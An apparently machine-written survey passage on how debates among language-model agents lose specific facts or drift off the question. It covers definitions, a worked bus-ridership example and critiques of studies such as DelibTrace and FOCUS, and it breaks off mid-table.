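# Trivialization of opinions and focus diversion in debates between language models

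## How language-model debates work and the two failures defined

In multi-agent debate, several language-model agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. Each agent is an instance of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, with its own prompt and sometimes its own role or evidence. Every agent speaks once per round. Researchers developed the method to make existing models more accurate without retraining them. They first used it on arithmetic and exam questions and have since applied it to areas such as policy and city planning, where there is often no answer key.

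Such a discussion can fail in two ways. In trivialization of opinions, the agents merge their specific claims into a general one that all of them can accept. In focus diversion, they use their rounds to discuss matters irrelevant to the question.

### The procedure

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic procedure. Each copy of the model, called an agent, first answers alone. A program then pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's next prompt and tells it to use them as additional information in writing an updated answer. The cycle then repeats with the new answers. Most of the paper's experiments used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds.

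In one of their worked examples, an agent uses its peer's working to correct its own answer. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly counts 595 gems, while the other makes an algebra mistake and answers 225. After reading its peer's working, which is specific enough to show where the first attempt went wrong, the second agent corrects the number of rubies but miscounts the emeralds, and it reaches 595 one round later. On a hundred grade-school problems, a single agent was 77% accurate, a plain majority vote 81%, and debate 85%.

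Three procedures can turn a debate into a single result. In a vote, the most common answer wins. In a consensus procedure, the agents continue until they agree or until one of them drafts a text the others accept. In the third, a separate judge, usually another model, reads the discussion and decides. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies and found no accepted definition of debate. Some researchers require a common final answer, some do not, and some have a judge decide. Voting was the most common choice, more by convention than because anyone had systematically compared the alternatives.

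The choice affects how much of the discussion carries into the final decision. In the voting set-up of *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), each agent first gets a prompt to extract its solution and remove explanations and statements of agreement or disagreement. The agents then vote on the solutions by number, using a ballot that omits the reasons they gave one another.

"Debate" also refers to an older proposal with a different purpose. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two agents each state an answer, then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks the winner. The game is meant to let people supervise systems that know more than they do, and it relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. An agent that abandons its line of argument in this game concedes, whereas the cooperative procedure of Du and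 colleagues has no penalty for changing the subject.

### An invented example: why bus ridership fell

In an invented example, a town's buses carried 1,000,000 trips in 2023 and 820,000 in 2025, and the council asks three agents why. Each agent holds a different file of town records. In round one, Agent A estimates that the end of evening service on the busiest route accounts for 110,000 of the lost trips. Agent B attributes 100,000 to a fare increase from $1.50 to $2.00, and Agent C attributes 30,000 to the local college moving a third of its classes online. These estimates add up to 240,000, but the town lost only 180,000 trips, so either some estimate is too high or the agents have counted some of the same riders twice. This disagreement is useful, and someone could start to resolve it by checking how far daytime trips fell, since the evening cut should explain little of that decline.

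Suppose instead that Agent A reads the other answers and writes in round two that service cuts and higher fares together explain much of the decline. Agent B agrees that price and service both mattered, and Agent C mentions changing travel habits. By round three, all of them have settled on the statement that several factors reduced ridership. This is true, but it doesn't help a council that must decide whether to restore the evening buses or lower the fare, and the agents have dropped the surplus 60,000 trips without explaining them.

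In a second version of the debate, the first round is the same, but in round two Agent B asks what "ridership" means, since a passenger who changes buses boards twice. Agent A replies that transit agencies usually count boardings, while Agent C prefers to count whole journeys. The agents spend all of round three on the merits of counting boardings, journeys or individual riders, and nobody mentions the evening service, the fare or the college again. The town counted ridership the same way in both years, so no definition the agents chose would change the explanation.

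The first run is a case of trivialization of opinions, which means replacing specific claims with a more general claim that drops details the question depends on. A general claim that keeps those details is not trivialization. If the agents had agreed that the evening cut reduced trips by roughly twice as much as the fare rise did, the council would still have had the information it needed. The second run is a case of focus diversion, which means shifting the discussion to words, aspects or topics that do not help answer the question. Talk about definitions is not always a diversion. If the town had switched from counting boardings to counting journeys in 2024, part of the fall would only reflect the new counting method, and Agent B's query would have been the best contribution to the debate.

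Either failure can occur without the other. In the first run, the agents never leave the subject of why people stopped taking the bus. In the second, they never weaken a claim, and the three causes remain in the record with their figures. Neither failure is the same as a wrong answer. "Several factors" is correct, and a vote held after the argument over wording might well identify the true main cause. Three agents could also stay on the subject, keep every figure, and unanimously blame the fare when the evening cut was the main cause.

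Published studies mostly measure related problems rather than these two failures. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, track problem drift, in which the score of a debate's current answer falls over successive rounds. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) is about factual attrition, the loss of facts that the agents held at the start. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, report agents giving up correct answers in favour of agreement, a form of conformity.

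### Why multiple-choice tests hide both

Multiple-choice questions conceal both failures. If the bus question offers the evening cut, the fare, the college and the weather as options, those options fix how specific the answer will be. Agents whose claims have been reduced to "several factors", which is not an option, must still pick a letter, and so must agents who have spent two rounds on the meaning of "ridership". The scoring program receives a letter either way. In the tests reported in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), the model doesn't even need to state an answer, because after a closing prompt the program takes whichever option the model rates most probable. Arithmetic problems conceal the failures in the same way, since they accept only a number.

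Free-text tasks can reveal both failures if the scoring captures them. Du and colleagues had agents write short biographies of computer scientists, then asked ChatGPT whether each biography was consistent with each fact on a reference list. ChatGPT could answer yes, no or uncertain, and facts marked uncertain were ignored. A fact that a biography leaves out is likely to be marked uncertain, so the omission has little effect on the score. The same paper describes agents dropping facts on which they disagreed, and presents this as a strength because models tend to invent such details. Debate raised the score from 66.0% to 73.8%, but some of that gain may come from writing less, which the score doesn't separate from improved accuracy.

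*Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) observes that most of the field looks at outcomes in this way. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues add in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* that consensus, majority votes and scores from a judging model can all miss when agents agree too early or one agent dominates the discussion.

### Whether debate beats simpler methods

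A debate among three agents over three rounds calls the model nine times, so comparing it with one answer from one agent doesn't separate the benefit of debate from the benefit of making several attempts. A fairer baseline is self-consistency, which samples several answers independently and takes the most common one.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, made that comparison for the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They ran five debate frameworks on nine benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, leaving out "vague" tasks such as translation because they considered the metrics unstable. With GPT-4o-mini, self-consistency beat all five frameworks on five of the seven benchmarks where they tried it. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, it scored 82.1%, while the debate frameworks ranged from 67.9% to 80.4%. A single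 agent asked to reason step by step scored 80.7%. Debate did better on some tasks, including the harder mathematics problems, where the best framework scored 75.9% against 74.0% for self-consistency. According to *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, the frameworks did poorly partly because they overturned too many correct answers. Agents reacted to the difference between a peer's final answer and their own, and paid too little attention to where the reasoning diverged. Mixing models looked more promising. Two copies of Llama 3.1 70B and one of GPT-4o-mini scored 88.2% on MMLU, higher than three copies of either model.

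Newer results mostly agree. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that three agents debating for three rounds scored 6.6 percentage points higher on MMLU than a single answer, but had no advantage over a vote among nine independent samples. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents that corrected their own work in isolation generally did better than agents that debated. On a hard arithmetic set, the model Ministral scored 48.3% with self-correction and 20.7% with debate, and the debate used more than twice as much text.

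*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examines the result tables of nine studies. In 74% of 474 comparisons with repeated sampling or with a method on a matched budget, the multi-agent system did not perform better. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this share probably doesn't represent the whole literature. The choice of baseline can also change the conclusion. In an experiment by Choi and colleagues, from the same collection, a five-agent debate was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single answer and 74.7% for a majority vote on the agents' first-round answers, taken before any agent had read another's.

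Information theory gives a reason to expect something like this when identical agents all receive the same prompt. Let Y be the correct answer, X the shared prompt and H the transcript of the debate. Then I(Y; H | X) = 0, where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Given the prompt, the transcript contains no further information about the answer. Debate can still help, because a model rarely extracts everything from a prompt at the first attempt, but more samples or longer reasoning can help in the same way.

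The argument does not cover agents with different evidence, like the three in the bus example. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested that case with five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, choosing among four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further criteria that favoured the right one. Debate found the right candidate 18.2% of the time. That was better than a vote among agents with the same partial views (7.7%) but worse than random guessing (25%), and the same model scored 92.5% when it saw all the evidence. In 94% of the cases, at least one agent left out some of its private criteria, so the specific evidence was lost more because agents did not mention it than because they generalized it.

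Wunderlich and colleagues report the main result in debate's favor. On 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, debate among four copies of Llama 3.1 70B scored 70.0%, against 68.7% for self-consistency with a comparable amount of computing, a difference of 13 questions. Adding rounds did not reliably improve the score, and the best debate score came with only two rounds. The models in these head-to-head tests are small or, by late 2026, old, and the results could differ with stronger ones.

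But self-consistency also has a limit, because it needs answers that a program can match and count. Du and colleagues left the majority vote out of their biography test for this reason. A program can't tally, for example, three paragraphs on why people stopped taking the bus. Someone has to choose among the drafts or write a joint text, and in a joint text, a vague statement like "several factors reduced ridership" can be accepted as an answer.

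## How specific claims turn into general ones

To study how a debate arrives at a vague statement such as "several factors reduced ridership," researchers need a way to show that one claim is more general than another. Logic offers an exact test. Claim A is more specific than claim B if A implies B and B does not imply A. In the bus example, suppose the evening cut reduced ridership by 110,000 trips, the fare increase by 40,000 and the college's online classes by 30,000. These figures imply that several factors reduced ridership. The general claim does not imply the figures, because it would also be true if the fare increase had reduced ridership by 110,000 trips and the evening cut by 40,000.

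*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) puts the same idea in terms of possible worlds, the different ways things could be. The less specific a claim is, the more worlds it is true in. A claim that is true in every world amounts to declining to answer.

When agents replace a specific claim A with a more general claim B, B allows some situations that A rules out. The step is trivialization if the right answer would be different in any of those situations, because the agents have then dropped information that could change the answer.

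Suppose that only the main cause is in doubt in the bus example, and that it is the evening cut, the fare increase or the college. "The evening cut was the main cause" allows one possible world. "One of the town's own decisions was the main cause" allows two, because the town made both the evening cut and the fare increase. If the council only wants to know whether the problem was of its own making, the second claim is as good as the first. If it wants to know which decision to reverse, the second claim is too general, and agents who retreat to it have trivialized the debate.

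The test covers only changes that weaken a claim. An agent that replaces "mainly the evening cut" with "mainly the fare" has changed its mind, since neither claim implies the other. Factual attrition can be a form of trivialization under this test, because a message that states ten facts implies a message that states only three of them. An agent that stops mentioning the other seven has become more general without rewording anything.

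### Summaries, hedges, compromises and a memory without numbers

A fair summary is deliberately more general than its source, and you can't judge whether it is fair without knowing what it is for. If agents rounded 110,000 lost trips to "more than 100,000", the council would still know which decision hurt most. But if restoring the evening buses paid for itself only above 105,000 trips, the council couldn't tell from the rounded figure whether it would.

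Hedging is harder to classify. People who are unsure often give a less precise answer instead of adding "probably", and Jiang and colleagues built a method that makes a language model do the same. A program asks the model the same question many times and groups the answers by meaning. It starts with the most common answer and adds the closest alternatives step by step. If the question is when Brexit happened and the most common answer is 2020, the program adds 2019 before 2016, even if the model gave 2016 more often. The model then writes a claim that covers each set, such as "in 2019 or 2020".

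Calibrating on questions with known answers determines how wide the set must be. The aim is P(R ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α, where R is the expected rate of wrong claims, ε the highest rate the user will tolerate and α the accepted chance of missing that target. With this approach, a 7-billion-parameter model was more accurate than GPT-4o on a difficult set of factual questions. The scoring deliberately did not penalize generality, so the model could gain accuracy by giving vaguer answers.

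When a question asks for a year, the answer "2019 or 2020" leaves out the detail that the question depends on, so the bare test would count every such hedge as trivialization. That seems wrong, because a model that cannot tell 2019 from 2020 had no good grounds for answering "2020". The test should also require the general claim to allow a possibility that the specific claim excluded and that the agents' evidence rules out. With this condition, dropping precision that nobody could support does not count as trivialization.

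The agents in the bus debate have good reason to hedge, because their estimates add up to more trips than the town lost. Suppose their three causes explain the whole decline of 180,000 trips and each estimate is an upper limit. The fare then accounts for at most 100,000 lost trips, the college for at most 30,000, and the evening cut for at most 110,000. Since the three must add up to 180,000, the evening cut accounts for at least 50,000 and the fare for at least 40,000. The agents can't tell which of those two mattered more, but they can rule out the college as the main cause. Agents who settle for "Several factors reduced ridership" lose that conclusion.

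The same condition applies to claims that agents withdraw under criticism. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) describes a debate between two models, Inkling and GPT-5.6 Terra, which both completely disagreed that a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Terra accepted Inkling's conclusion but objected to two of its supporting arguments, that everyone is suited to university and that attending one is a basic right. Inkling accepted both corrections and rewrote its position, but kept its answer. The new position may claim less, but the answer did not depend on the claims Inkling withdrew.

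A compromise can make the claims in a debate more general or keep them specific. If Agent A wants the evening buses back and Agent B wants a lower fare, "the council should consider both" leaves out everything they disagreed about. A compromise with conditions might be to restore the buses first if daytime trips fell by less than 50,000, and to lower the fare first if they fell by more. Neither agent's position implies this rule, so the agents have done more than weaken their claims. They have also identified a figure that somebody can look up to settle the matter.

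In *Remember and Reweight*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) deliberately remove details from debates. Their system gives each agent a memory of past debates, so it can look up what happened when a group was in a similar position. A model summarizes each round in two sentences, one on who agrees with whom and what has changed, the other on the argument or social pressure behind the current direction. The prompt forbids numbers, equations, variable names and answer choices. For the gem problem described earlier, a summary could report that two agents had different totals and that one corrected itself after reading the other's working, but it could not mention the number 595.

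If this summary were the only record of the debate, it would be a clear case of trivialization, because it fits both debates that reached the right total and debates that reached the wrong one. But a general summary does little harm when the specific record is still available, and this system stores the summary beside the question, every agent's full response and the correct answer. To find a similar debate, it searches by the question, the agent's last response, the summary and the level of agreement. The abstract wording presumably helps match a debate about gems to one about train times that unfolded similarly, although Jin and colleagues did not test summaries that were allowed to include numbers. Their full retrieval method averaged 66.3% accuracy across two models and two benchmarks, compared with 64.7% when the system searched by the question alone.

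### How DelibTrace counts facts

In many debates, nothing ensures that the agents can consult that record. For example, in DelibTrace, the measurement framework in *The Deliberative Illusion*, GPT-5 condenses the background of each case before the debate begins. It splits the background into atomic facts, short statements that each make one checkable point, then merges overlapping facts and deletes minor ones. This reduces the average news article from 47 facts to about 16 and the average ethics case from 32 to about 12.

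GPT-5 next labels a fact issue-critical if it could influence a yes-or-no answer to the question under debate. It gave this label to about half of the news facts and nearly two-thirds of the ethics facts. The label roughly matches the requirement that the dropped part could change the answer, but GPT-5 labels each fact separately, and whether one fact matters can depend on what the others already establish. Human annotators only partly confirmed the labels. When asked which of two facts was critical, they agreed with GPT-5 76.7% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

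The 710 ethics cases come from Reddit posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts that had divided human readers. For the 1,044 news cases, GPT-5 picked articles likely to cause controversy and wrote a yes-or-no question for each.

GPT-5 also arranges the facts of each case into four partial perspectives, which can overlap but must together include every fact. Each agent receives one perspective and an assigned stance, yes or no, and writes an opening post. Three rounds of discussion follow. In a fully connected network, each agent reads the messages of all the others. In a chain, it reads only those of its immediate neighbours, and in a binary tree, those of the agent above it and up to two below. In the main experiments, all the agents in a debate were copies of the same model, either GPT-4.1 or the smaller "flash" version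 of Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5. After each round, GPT-5 checks every message against the full list of facts and marks the facts that the message supports.

The scores rest on the Jaccard index, which measures how far two sets overlap:

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

The numerator counts the items in both sets, and the denominator counts the items in either. Let Bᵢ be the facts that agent i received and B̂ᵢ the facts that GPT-5 finds in its latest message. With N agents, the two retention scores are:

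System retention = J(B₁ ∪ … ∪ B_N, B̂₁ ∪ … ∪ B̂_N)

Agent retention = [J(B₁, B̂₁) + … + J(B_N, B̂_N)] / N

Stance entropy measures how divided the agents are. If p is the share of agents whose message implies yes, then:

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The bus example shows how retention is calculated. Agent A starts with fact 1, the evening cut, and fact 2, the 110,000 trips lost to it. Agent B starts with fact 3, the fare increase, and fact 4, the 100,000 trips lost to it. Agent C starts with fact 5, the online classes, and fact 6, the 30,000 trips lost to them. After a round of debate, A and B each mention facts 1 and 3, while C mentions facts 3 and 5. Together they still state three of the six facts, the causes without the figures, so system retention is 50%. Each agent has kept one of its own two facts and added one from a peer. That makes one kept fact out of three in total, so agent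 retention is 33%.

Suppose the question is whether to restore the evening buses first. If A says yes while B and C say no, the entropy of their stances is 0.92, using base-2 logarithms. It falls to 0 if A switches to no. An even split would have an entropy of 1.

The agent-level score can also be the same for a debate that lost half its facts and one in which every agent learned all of them. If every agent in this calculation had instead stated all six facts, system retention would be 100%, but each agent would still score only 2/6, or 33%, because the four facts it learned from its peers enlarge the union.

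This affects the real results because GPT-5 checks each message against the complete list of critical facts, not just the agent's own. In an average ethics case, an agent starts with 4.3 of the 7.6 critical facts, so it would score about 57% if it stated every fact it started with. In an average news case, it would score about 46%. *The Deliberative Illusion* reports that agent-level retention of critical facts fell by 60.5 to 84.8 percentage points, but some of that drop may come from agents sharing information, which is the purpose of the debate.

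System retention is the share of facts that at least one agent still mentions. It avoids this flaw because the agents together begin with the whole list, and nothing they learn can enlarge it.

### How much the agents stopped mentioning

By the third round, the system-level score for critical facts had fallen by 21.7 to 72.7 percentage points, depending on the model, the type of case and the network. (The paper's text gives the upper end as 72.4, but its results table includes one larger loss.) The table below gives the percentage of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned when every agent could read every other's messages. Before the debate, these figures were all between 99.8% and 100%.

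| Model | Ethics, round 1 | Ethics, round 2 | Ethics, round 3 | News, round 1 | News, round 2 | News, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.0 | 60.1 | 46.5 | 65.9 | 43.5 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 92.9 | 84.7 | 76.7 | 84.9 | 72.7 | 64.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 95.2 | 85.2 | 78.3 | 92.4 | 80.0 | 71.5 |

The number of facts that survived depended far more on the model than on the network. GPT-4.1 kept fewer facts in the tree and the chain, where its agents read fewer messages, but each of the other two models kept about the same number in all three networks. Facts were not lost at random in the GPT-4.1 news debates, where agents kept 32.2% of critical facts, compared with 20.4% of all facts.

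One published transcript shows this loss. In this ethics case, a woman writes that she and her boyfriend have paid for a trip abroad, but he has not renewed his passport. She is tired of reminding him, and plans to say nothing more and travel alone if necessary. A GPT-4.1 agent notes in its opening post that the passport expired in May 2018. One round later, it refers only to "how long his passport's been expired". In the next two rounds, it does not mention the passport and instead writes sentences such as "Relationships ideally balance support with accountability". The agent begins with six facts and ends with two of them plus one from a peer, for a score of 2/7, or 28.6%. It also moves from calling the woman wrong to a position near the middle.

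The change from a date to "how long" is a small example of a specific claim becoming a general one, while dropping the passport is an omission. DelibTrace counts both as lost facts, because GPT-5 has instructions to reject a fact that a message only partly supports.

In this experiment, the agents see their fact lists only once, before the opening post. Each later prompt contains only the question, the agent's own previous message and the messages it receives from others. Once a fact has dropped out of all the messages, the agents cannot recover it, even though a person reading the whole transcript could. An omission from the final message is less serious, because the agent may only have been avoiding repetition. The losses might be much smaller if each agent's list stayed in its prompt, because an agent could then leave a fact out of a message and still have access to it.

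The instructions also change after the opening post. The first prompt requires the agent to mention all its facts, which explains the near-perfect starting scores. Later prompts require it to keep its facts "as much as possible" while writing one coherent paragraph that considers other views. The agent would probably lose some facts under those instructions even without a debate.

To measure that loss, the researchers had agents revise their own messages for three rounds without reading anyone else's. With GPT-4.1 on the news cases, these isolated agents lost 19.2% of the critical facts, compared with 67.8% for agents in a full discussion. This is strong evidence that reading other agents' messages increased the loss, at least for that model.

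The cause of this loss is less clear. *The Deliberative Illusion* attributes it to how agents answer and condense one another's messages as they move towards agreement. A simpler explanation is that they lack room. An isolated agent has about five facts to fit into its paragraph, while an agent in a discussion may read about 16, along with several agents' arguments. The differences between models fit this explanation. When the researchers asked each model to describe 100 news articles briefly, GPT-4.1 used 87 words on average, Qwen 133 and Gemini 146, and GPT-4.1 also lost the most facts in debate. It would be useful to test this further by giving one agent all the messages and asking it to condense them into a paragraph with no discussion.

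Stance entropy fell along with the number of facts. In the GPT-4.1 debates, it fell from round to round in both types of case and in all three networks, so agents that began on opposite sides moved towards the same one. The two declines may have different causes, since agents told to be stubborn kept more varied stances but still lost facts at much the same rate.

The researchers had also assigned the initial stances, and an agent may give up a position more easily if it didn't choose it. Qian let newer models choose their own answers to 50 opinion questions before debating. Their final answers matched their initial ones in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, depending on the group of models. Those debates used different questions and prompts, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the finding that DelibTrace's agents usually ended on the answer their model gave when asked directly.

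### Whether the surviving facts are more abstract

GPT-5 rated how abstract each retained and lost fact was, on a scale from 1 (a fine detail) to 5 (a highly compressed statement). Retained facts were more abstract on average (2.73) than lost facts (2.33), as expected if debates trivialize opinions. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.005).

The difference in concreteness between retained and lost facts is also small. The typical fact of either kind falls between 2 ("mostly concrete") and 3 ("mixed") on GPT-5's scale. With nearly 25,000 facts in the benchmark, even a slight difference can be statistically significant. GPT-5 alone rated the facts, and it also wrote them and judged which had survived.

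The scoring method could also produce part of the gap by itself. General facts are easier to express by accident, because more sentences imply them. A paragraph about a boyfriend who keeps ignoring reminders supports "the couple have argued about responsibility" more readily than "the passport expired in May 2018". If agents wrote shorter messages about random parts of the case, GPT-5 would probably still find more of the general facts in them than of the specific ones.

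The comparison covers different facts on the original list, so it shows that more abstract facts were more likely to survive, but not whether agents made specific facts more general. To find that out, researchers would have to follow individual claims through the rounds and apply the specificity test to each new version.

### Misleading remainders and wrong judgments

Losing facts matters most when the remaining ones give a false picture. Given the full list of facts for each case and the ones that survived, GPT-5 judged whether the surviving facts alone could seriously mislead a reader. When a fact counted as surviving if any agent still mentioned it, GPT-5 judged the surviving facts misleading in 31.0% of ethics cases after round one and 64.5% after round three. For news cases, the figure rose from 33.9% to 58.4%.

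The researchers also tested the common ground, meaning only the facts that every agent mentioned. GPT-5 judged these misleading in about 97% of ethics cases and 90% of news cases. Both figures were almost as high after the first round as after the third, probably because the agents began with different partial sets of facts and so had little in common before anyone spoke. The figures for facts that at least one agent still mentioned are better evidence of a change during the debate.

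However, nobody in this test was misled. GPT-5 could see exactly what was missing and was asked whether the omissions might mislead someone, which invites the answer yes. A comparison with fair summaries of the same length would have been useful, because they also leave out most of the listed facts. Cases that retained fewer facts were more often labelled "misleading", but the correlation was modest (−0.26 for ethics and −0.31 for news), so the share of facts retained accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. This fits the specificity test, under which losing one decisive condition can do more damage than losing five background details.

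The researchers also tested whether debate leads to wrong answers. They took 100 ethics cases on which human readers agreed almost unanimously and which a single model had judged correctly after reading the full story. When the same cases were debated and decided by majority vote, the final judgment was wrong in 19.2% of them. *The Deliberative Illusion* presents this as evidence that lost facts can change a judgment.

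The way the researchers selected the cases makes this number hard to interpret. As Qian points out, an answer can change simply because someone asks the model again. A model that was right once may have been lucky, and it will get some of the same cases wrong on a second attempt. If p is the chance of a correct answer on a given case, then among the cases that the model got right the first time, the expected accuracy on a second try is:

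E[p²] / E[p]

Here E is the average over all the cases the researchers selected from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is always right on half of those cases and right 60% of the time on the other half. Then E[p] is 0.80 and E[p²] is 0.68, which gives an accuracy of 85%. The model would get 15% of the selected cases wrong with no debate and no lost facts. The true error rate could be much lower, since these cases were easy for people, but *The Deliberative Illusion* reports no rerun that would show it. The debating agents also ran at a high temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random.

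Assigned stances could explain more of the errors. If the agents started as they did in the main experiment, some were told to argue for the wrong side and none had all the facts. A fairer comparison would give single agents the same partial facts and stances and have them vote without discussion. Without that comparison or a rerun, the 19.2% cannot be attributed to factual attrition.

### Constitutions drafted with and without a debate

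In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) report a milder effect of debate. They had language models write constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, one model played every part, including an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian and a neutral secretary. The debaters first drafted articles independently, then reacted to the pooled proposals and made closing arguments. The secretary wrote the constitution, and the debaters voted on it line by line.

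To isolate the effect of the debate, Ricaud and Galushko had an outside model draft each constitution twice with the same instructions, once from the original proposals alone and once from the record of the reactions and closing arguments. They repeated the comparison with a second outside model, then sorted the clauses of every draft into 11 themes.

The debate changed several themes' shares of the text by a few percentage points. Clauses on equality rose from 4.2% to 6.9%, those on existential integrity (such as protection from termination) from 11.2% to 13.2%, and those on shared resources from 1.0% to 2.7%. Transparency fell from 14.3% to 11.5%, cognitive autonomy from 20.5% to 18.4%, and governance from 7.9% to 5.9%. These shifts were larger than chance would produce. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that the debate redistributed emphasis and did not suppress the proposals' content. The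 clauses' novelty, measured by how far their wording was from existing law, did not change.

This counts against the idea that debate always strips out content, because no theme disappeared. But a theme can keep its share of the text while every clause within it becomes vaguer. For example, "No agent may be terminated without a hearing before three independent judges" and "no agent may be terminated arbitrarily" both belong under existential integrity. Replacing the first with the second would leave the theme's share unchanged, but an agent facing termination would lose the guarantee of a hearing. The novelty measure has the same limitation, since a clause can lose its details without becoming more or less similar to existing law.

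The finished constitutions from the original sessions contain many clauses of the vaguer kind. Of the 86 clauses on ending an agent, only 18 specify who may do it. Another 27 call for "due process", "adjudication" or similar without naming an adjudicator, and two-fifths offer no test beyond the word "arbitrary". Ricaud and Galushko call this hollowing, because the clauses use the language of a legal doctrine without the institution that makes it work.

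The debate may not have caused this, since the models may have written hollow clauses from the start and the format left little space for details. The original secretary was told to fit everything into two to four articles with three to five points each. It saw the closing arguments and a map of the reactions to the first proposals, but not the proposals themselves. A court named in a first proposal would therefore appear in the constitution only if someone mentioned it again during the debate or the secretary thought of it independently. The transcripts are public, so researchers could check how many first proposals named an adjudicator and how many of those adjudicators appear in the final text.

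## How debates leave the question

Agents can keep every detail of their claims and still waste a debate if those details have no bearing on the question, as the agents who argued over the meaning of "ridership" did. A reader can test for this focus diversion by considering each way the agents could settle the point they are discussing. If the best answer to the question would be the same in every case, the agents have left the question.

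Let s be a possible outcome of settling a disputed point, and let A(s) be the best answer to the debate's question given s and the rest of the evidence. The point is relevant if the evidence leaves open two outcomes, s₁ and s₂, for which A(s₁) ≠ A(s₂). If A(s) is the same for every open outcome, discussing the point is a diversion.

### Four cases in the bus debate

Suppose the three agents stop discussing the fall in bus ridership and start comparing the running costs of electric and diesel buses. Nothing they conclude about running costs can explain why ridership fell. A reader would notice the change of topic quickly because the vocabulary changes with it.

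Diversion is harder to notice when agents stay on the right topic but argue about a detail that doesn't matter. They might argue about whether the council passed the fare increase by five votes to four or by six to three. The fare was one of the proposed causes, but passengers paid $2.00 whatever the vote count was.

Agents can also keep rewording an answer they already share. If all three accept that the town lost about 110,000 trips because of the evening cut, they gain nothing by debating whether the cut "caused" or "led to" the loss. Replacing "caused" with "coincided with", however, would change the claim.

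A useful detour can look like a diversion. Suppose Agent C asks which classes the college moved online. The question seems to be about the college's timetable, but it could help explain why the agents' estimates add up to 60,000 more trips than the town lost. If the college moved its evening classes, the 30,000 trips that Agent C blames on the college may be among the 110,000 that Agent A blames on the evening cut, which would explain half of the surplus. If the college moved only morning classes, the agents must look for another explanation. The question was worth asking in either case, because the test depends on which answers were possible when Agent C asked it.

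Some points matter only in combination with others. The number of students who used to ride the evening bus is of little use by itself, but if the evening classes moved, it would show the size of the overlap. A contribution is therefore diverted only if it could not change the answer however the other open points were settled.

All this makes the test hard to apply to a transcript. Whoever applies it has to know which outcomes were possible and what answer each would have supported, and for an open question like the council's, that can be nearly as hard as answering the question. The test also doesn't account for how long the agents discuss a point, so a point with one chance in a thousand of changing the answer passes even if it takes up three rounds.

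### How FOCUS tracks a falling score

Becker and colleagues used a program to score the group's current answer after each round. They ran debates on samples from ten datasets. Three required the agents to write a paraphrase, a summary or a translation, six contained multiple-choice questions, and the last, IFEval, tests whether a model follows instructions exactly. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-70B, and some also used the smaller Qwen2-7B, both from 2024.

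Each debate had three agents with expert personas, such as "Cinema Expert", that Llama wrote for the problem. In each of seven rounds, every agent read the previous round's messages and the current solution, then agreed with it or proposed another. A vote at the end of each round decided which solution to carry forward.

The set-up encouraged agents to change their answers. In the prompt, the instruction to "improve the current solution" came before any mention that they could agree. In 99% of debates, the agents first agreed within two rounds, but the program made them continue to round seven. So in most rounds, they were revising an answer they had already accepted.

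Let mᵣ be the score after round r, from 0 for a wrong answer to 1 for a perfect one. The measure, called FOCUS, is the change since the round before:

FOCUSᵣ = mᵣ − mᵣ₋₁

A debate has problem drift if these changes add up to less than zero. The published sum starts at round one, but round one has no earlier round to be compared with, so the first usable value is for round two.

Take a debate whose answers score 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 over five rounds. The changes are 0, −0.2, −0.1 and +0.2, and they add up to −0.1. The same number comes from subtracting the first score from the last, 0.7 − 0.8, because every score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

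(m₂ − m₁) + (m₃ − m₂) + … + (mₙ − mₙ₋₁) = mₙ − m₁

The total therefore depends only on the first and last scores. A debate that went 0.8, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 would also get −0.1, although its agents changed course much more sharply. To find drift in the middle of a debate, one has to take the sum after every round. In the first example, these running totals are 0, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.1, so the debate drifts from round three onwards. It doesn't count as recovered, because its final score of 0.7 does not bring the total back to zero.

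FOCUS also needs a known correct answer or a reference text, which a running debate on a new question doesn't have. (DRIFTJudge and DRIFTPolicy, the programs that Becker and colleagues built to detect and correct drift, are attempts to manage without one.)

### Small losses and sudden switches

The table gives results for seven of the ten datasets, all with Llama-3.1 and voting. The recovery rate is a percentage of the debates that drifted, and the other figures are percentages of all debates.

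| Task | Drifted at some point | Recovered | Higher in round 7 than in round 1 | Lower in round 7 than in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (ETPC) | 88.6 | 19.8 | 26.5 | 69.5 |
| Translation (WMT19) | 76.3 | 8.5 | 13.2 | 69.9 |
| Summary (XSum) | 74.6 | 19.0 | 37.9 | 54.1 |
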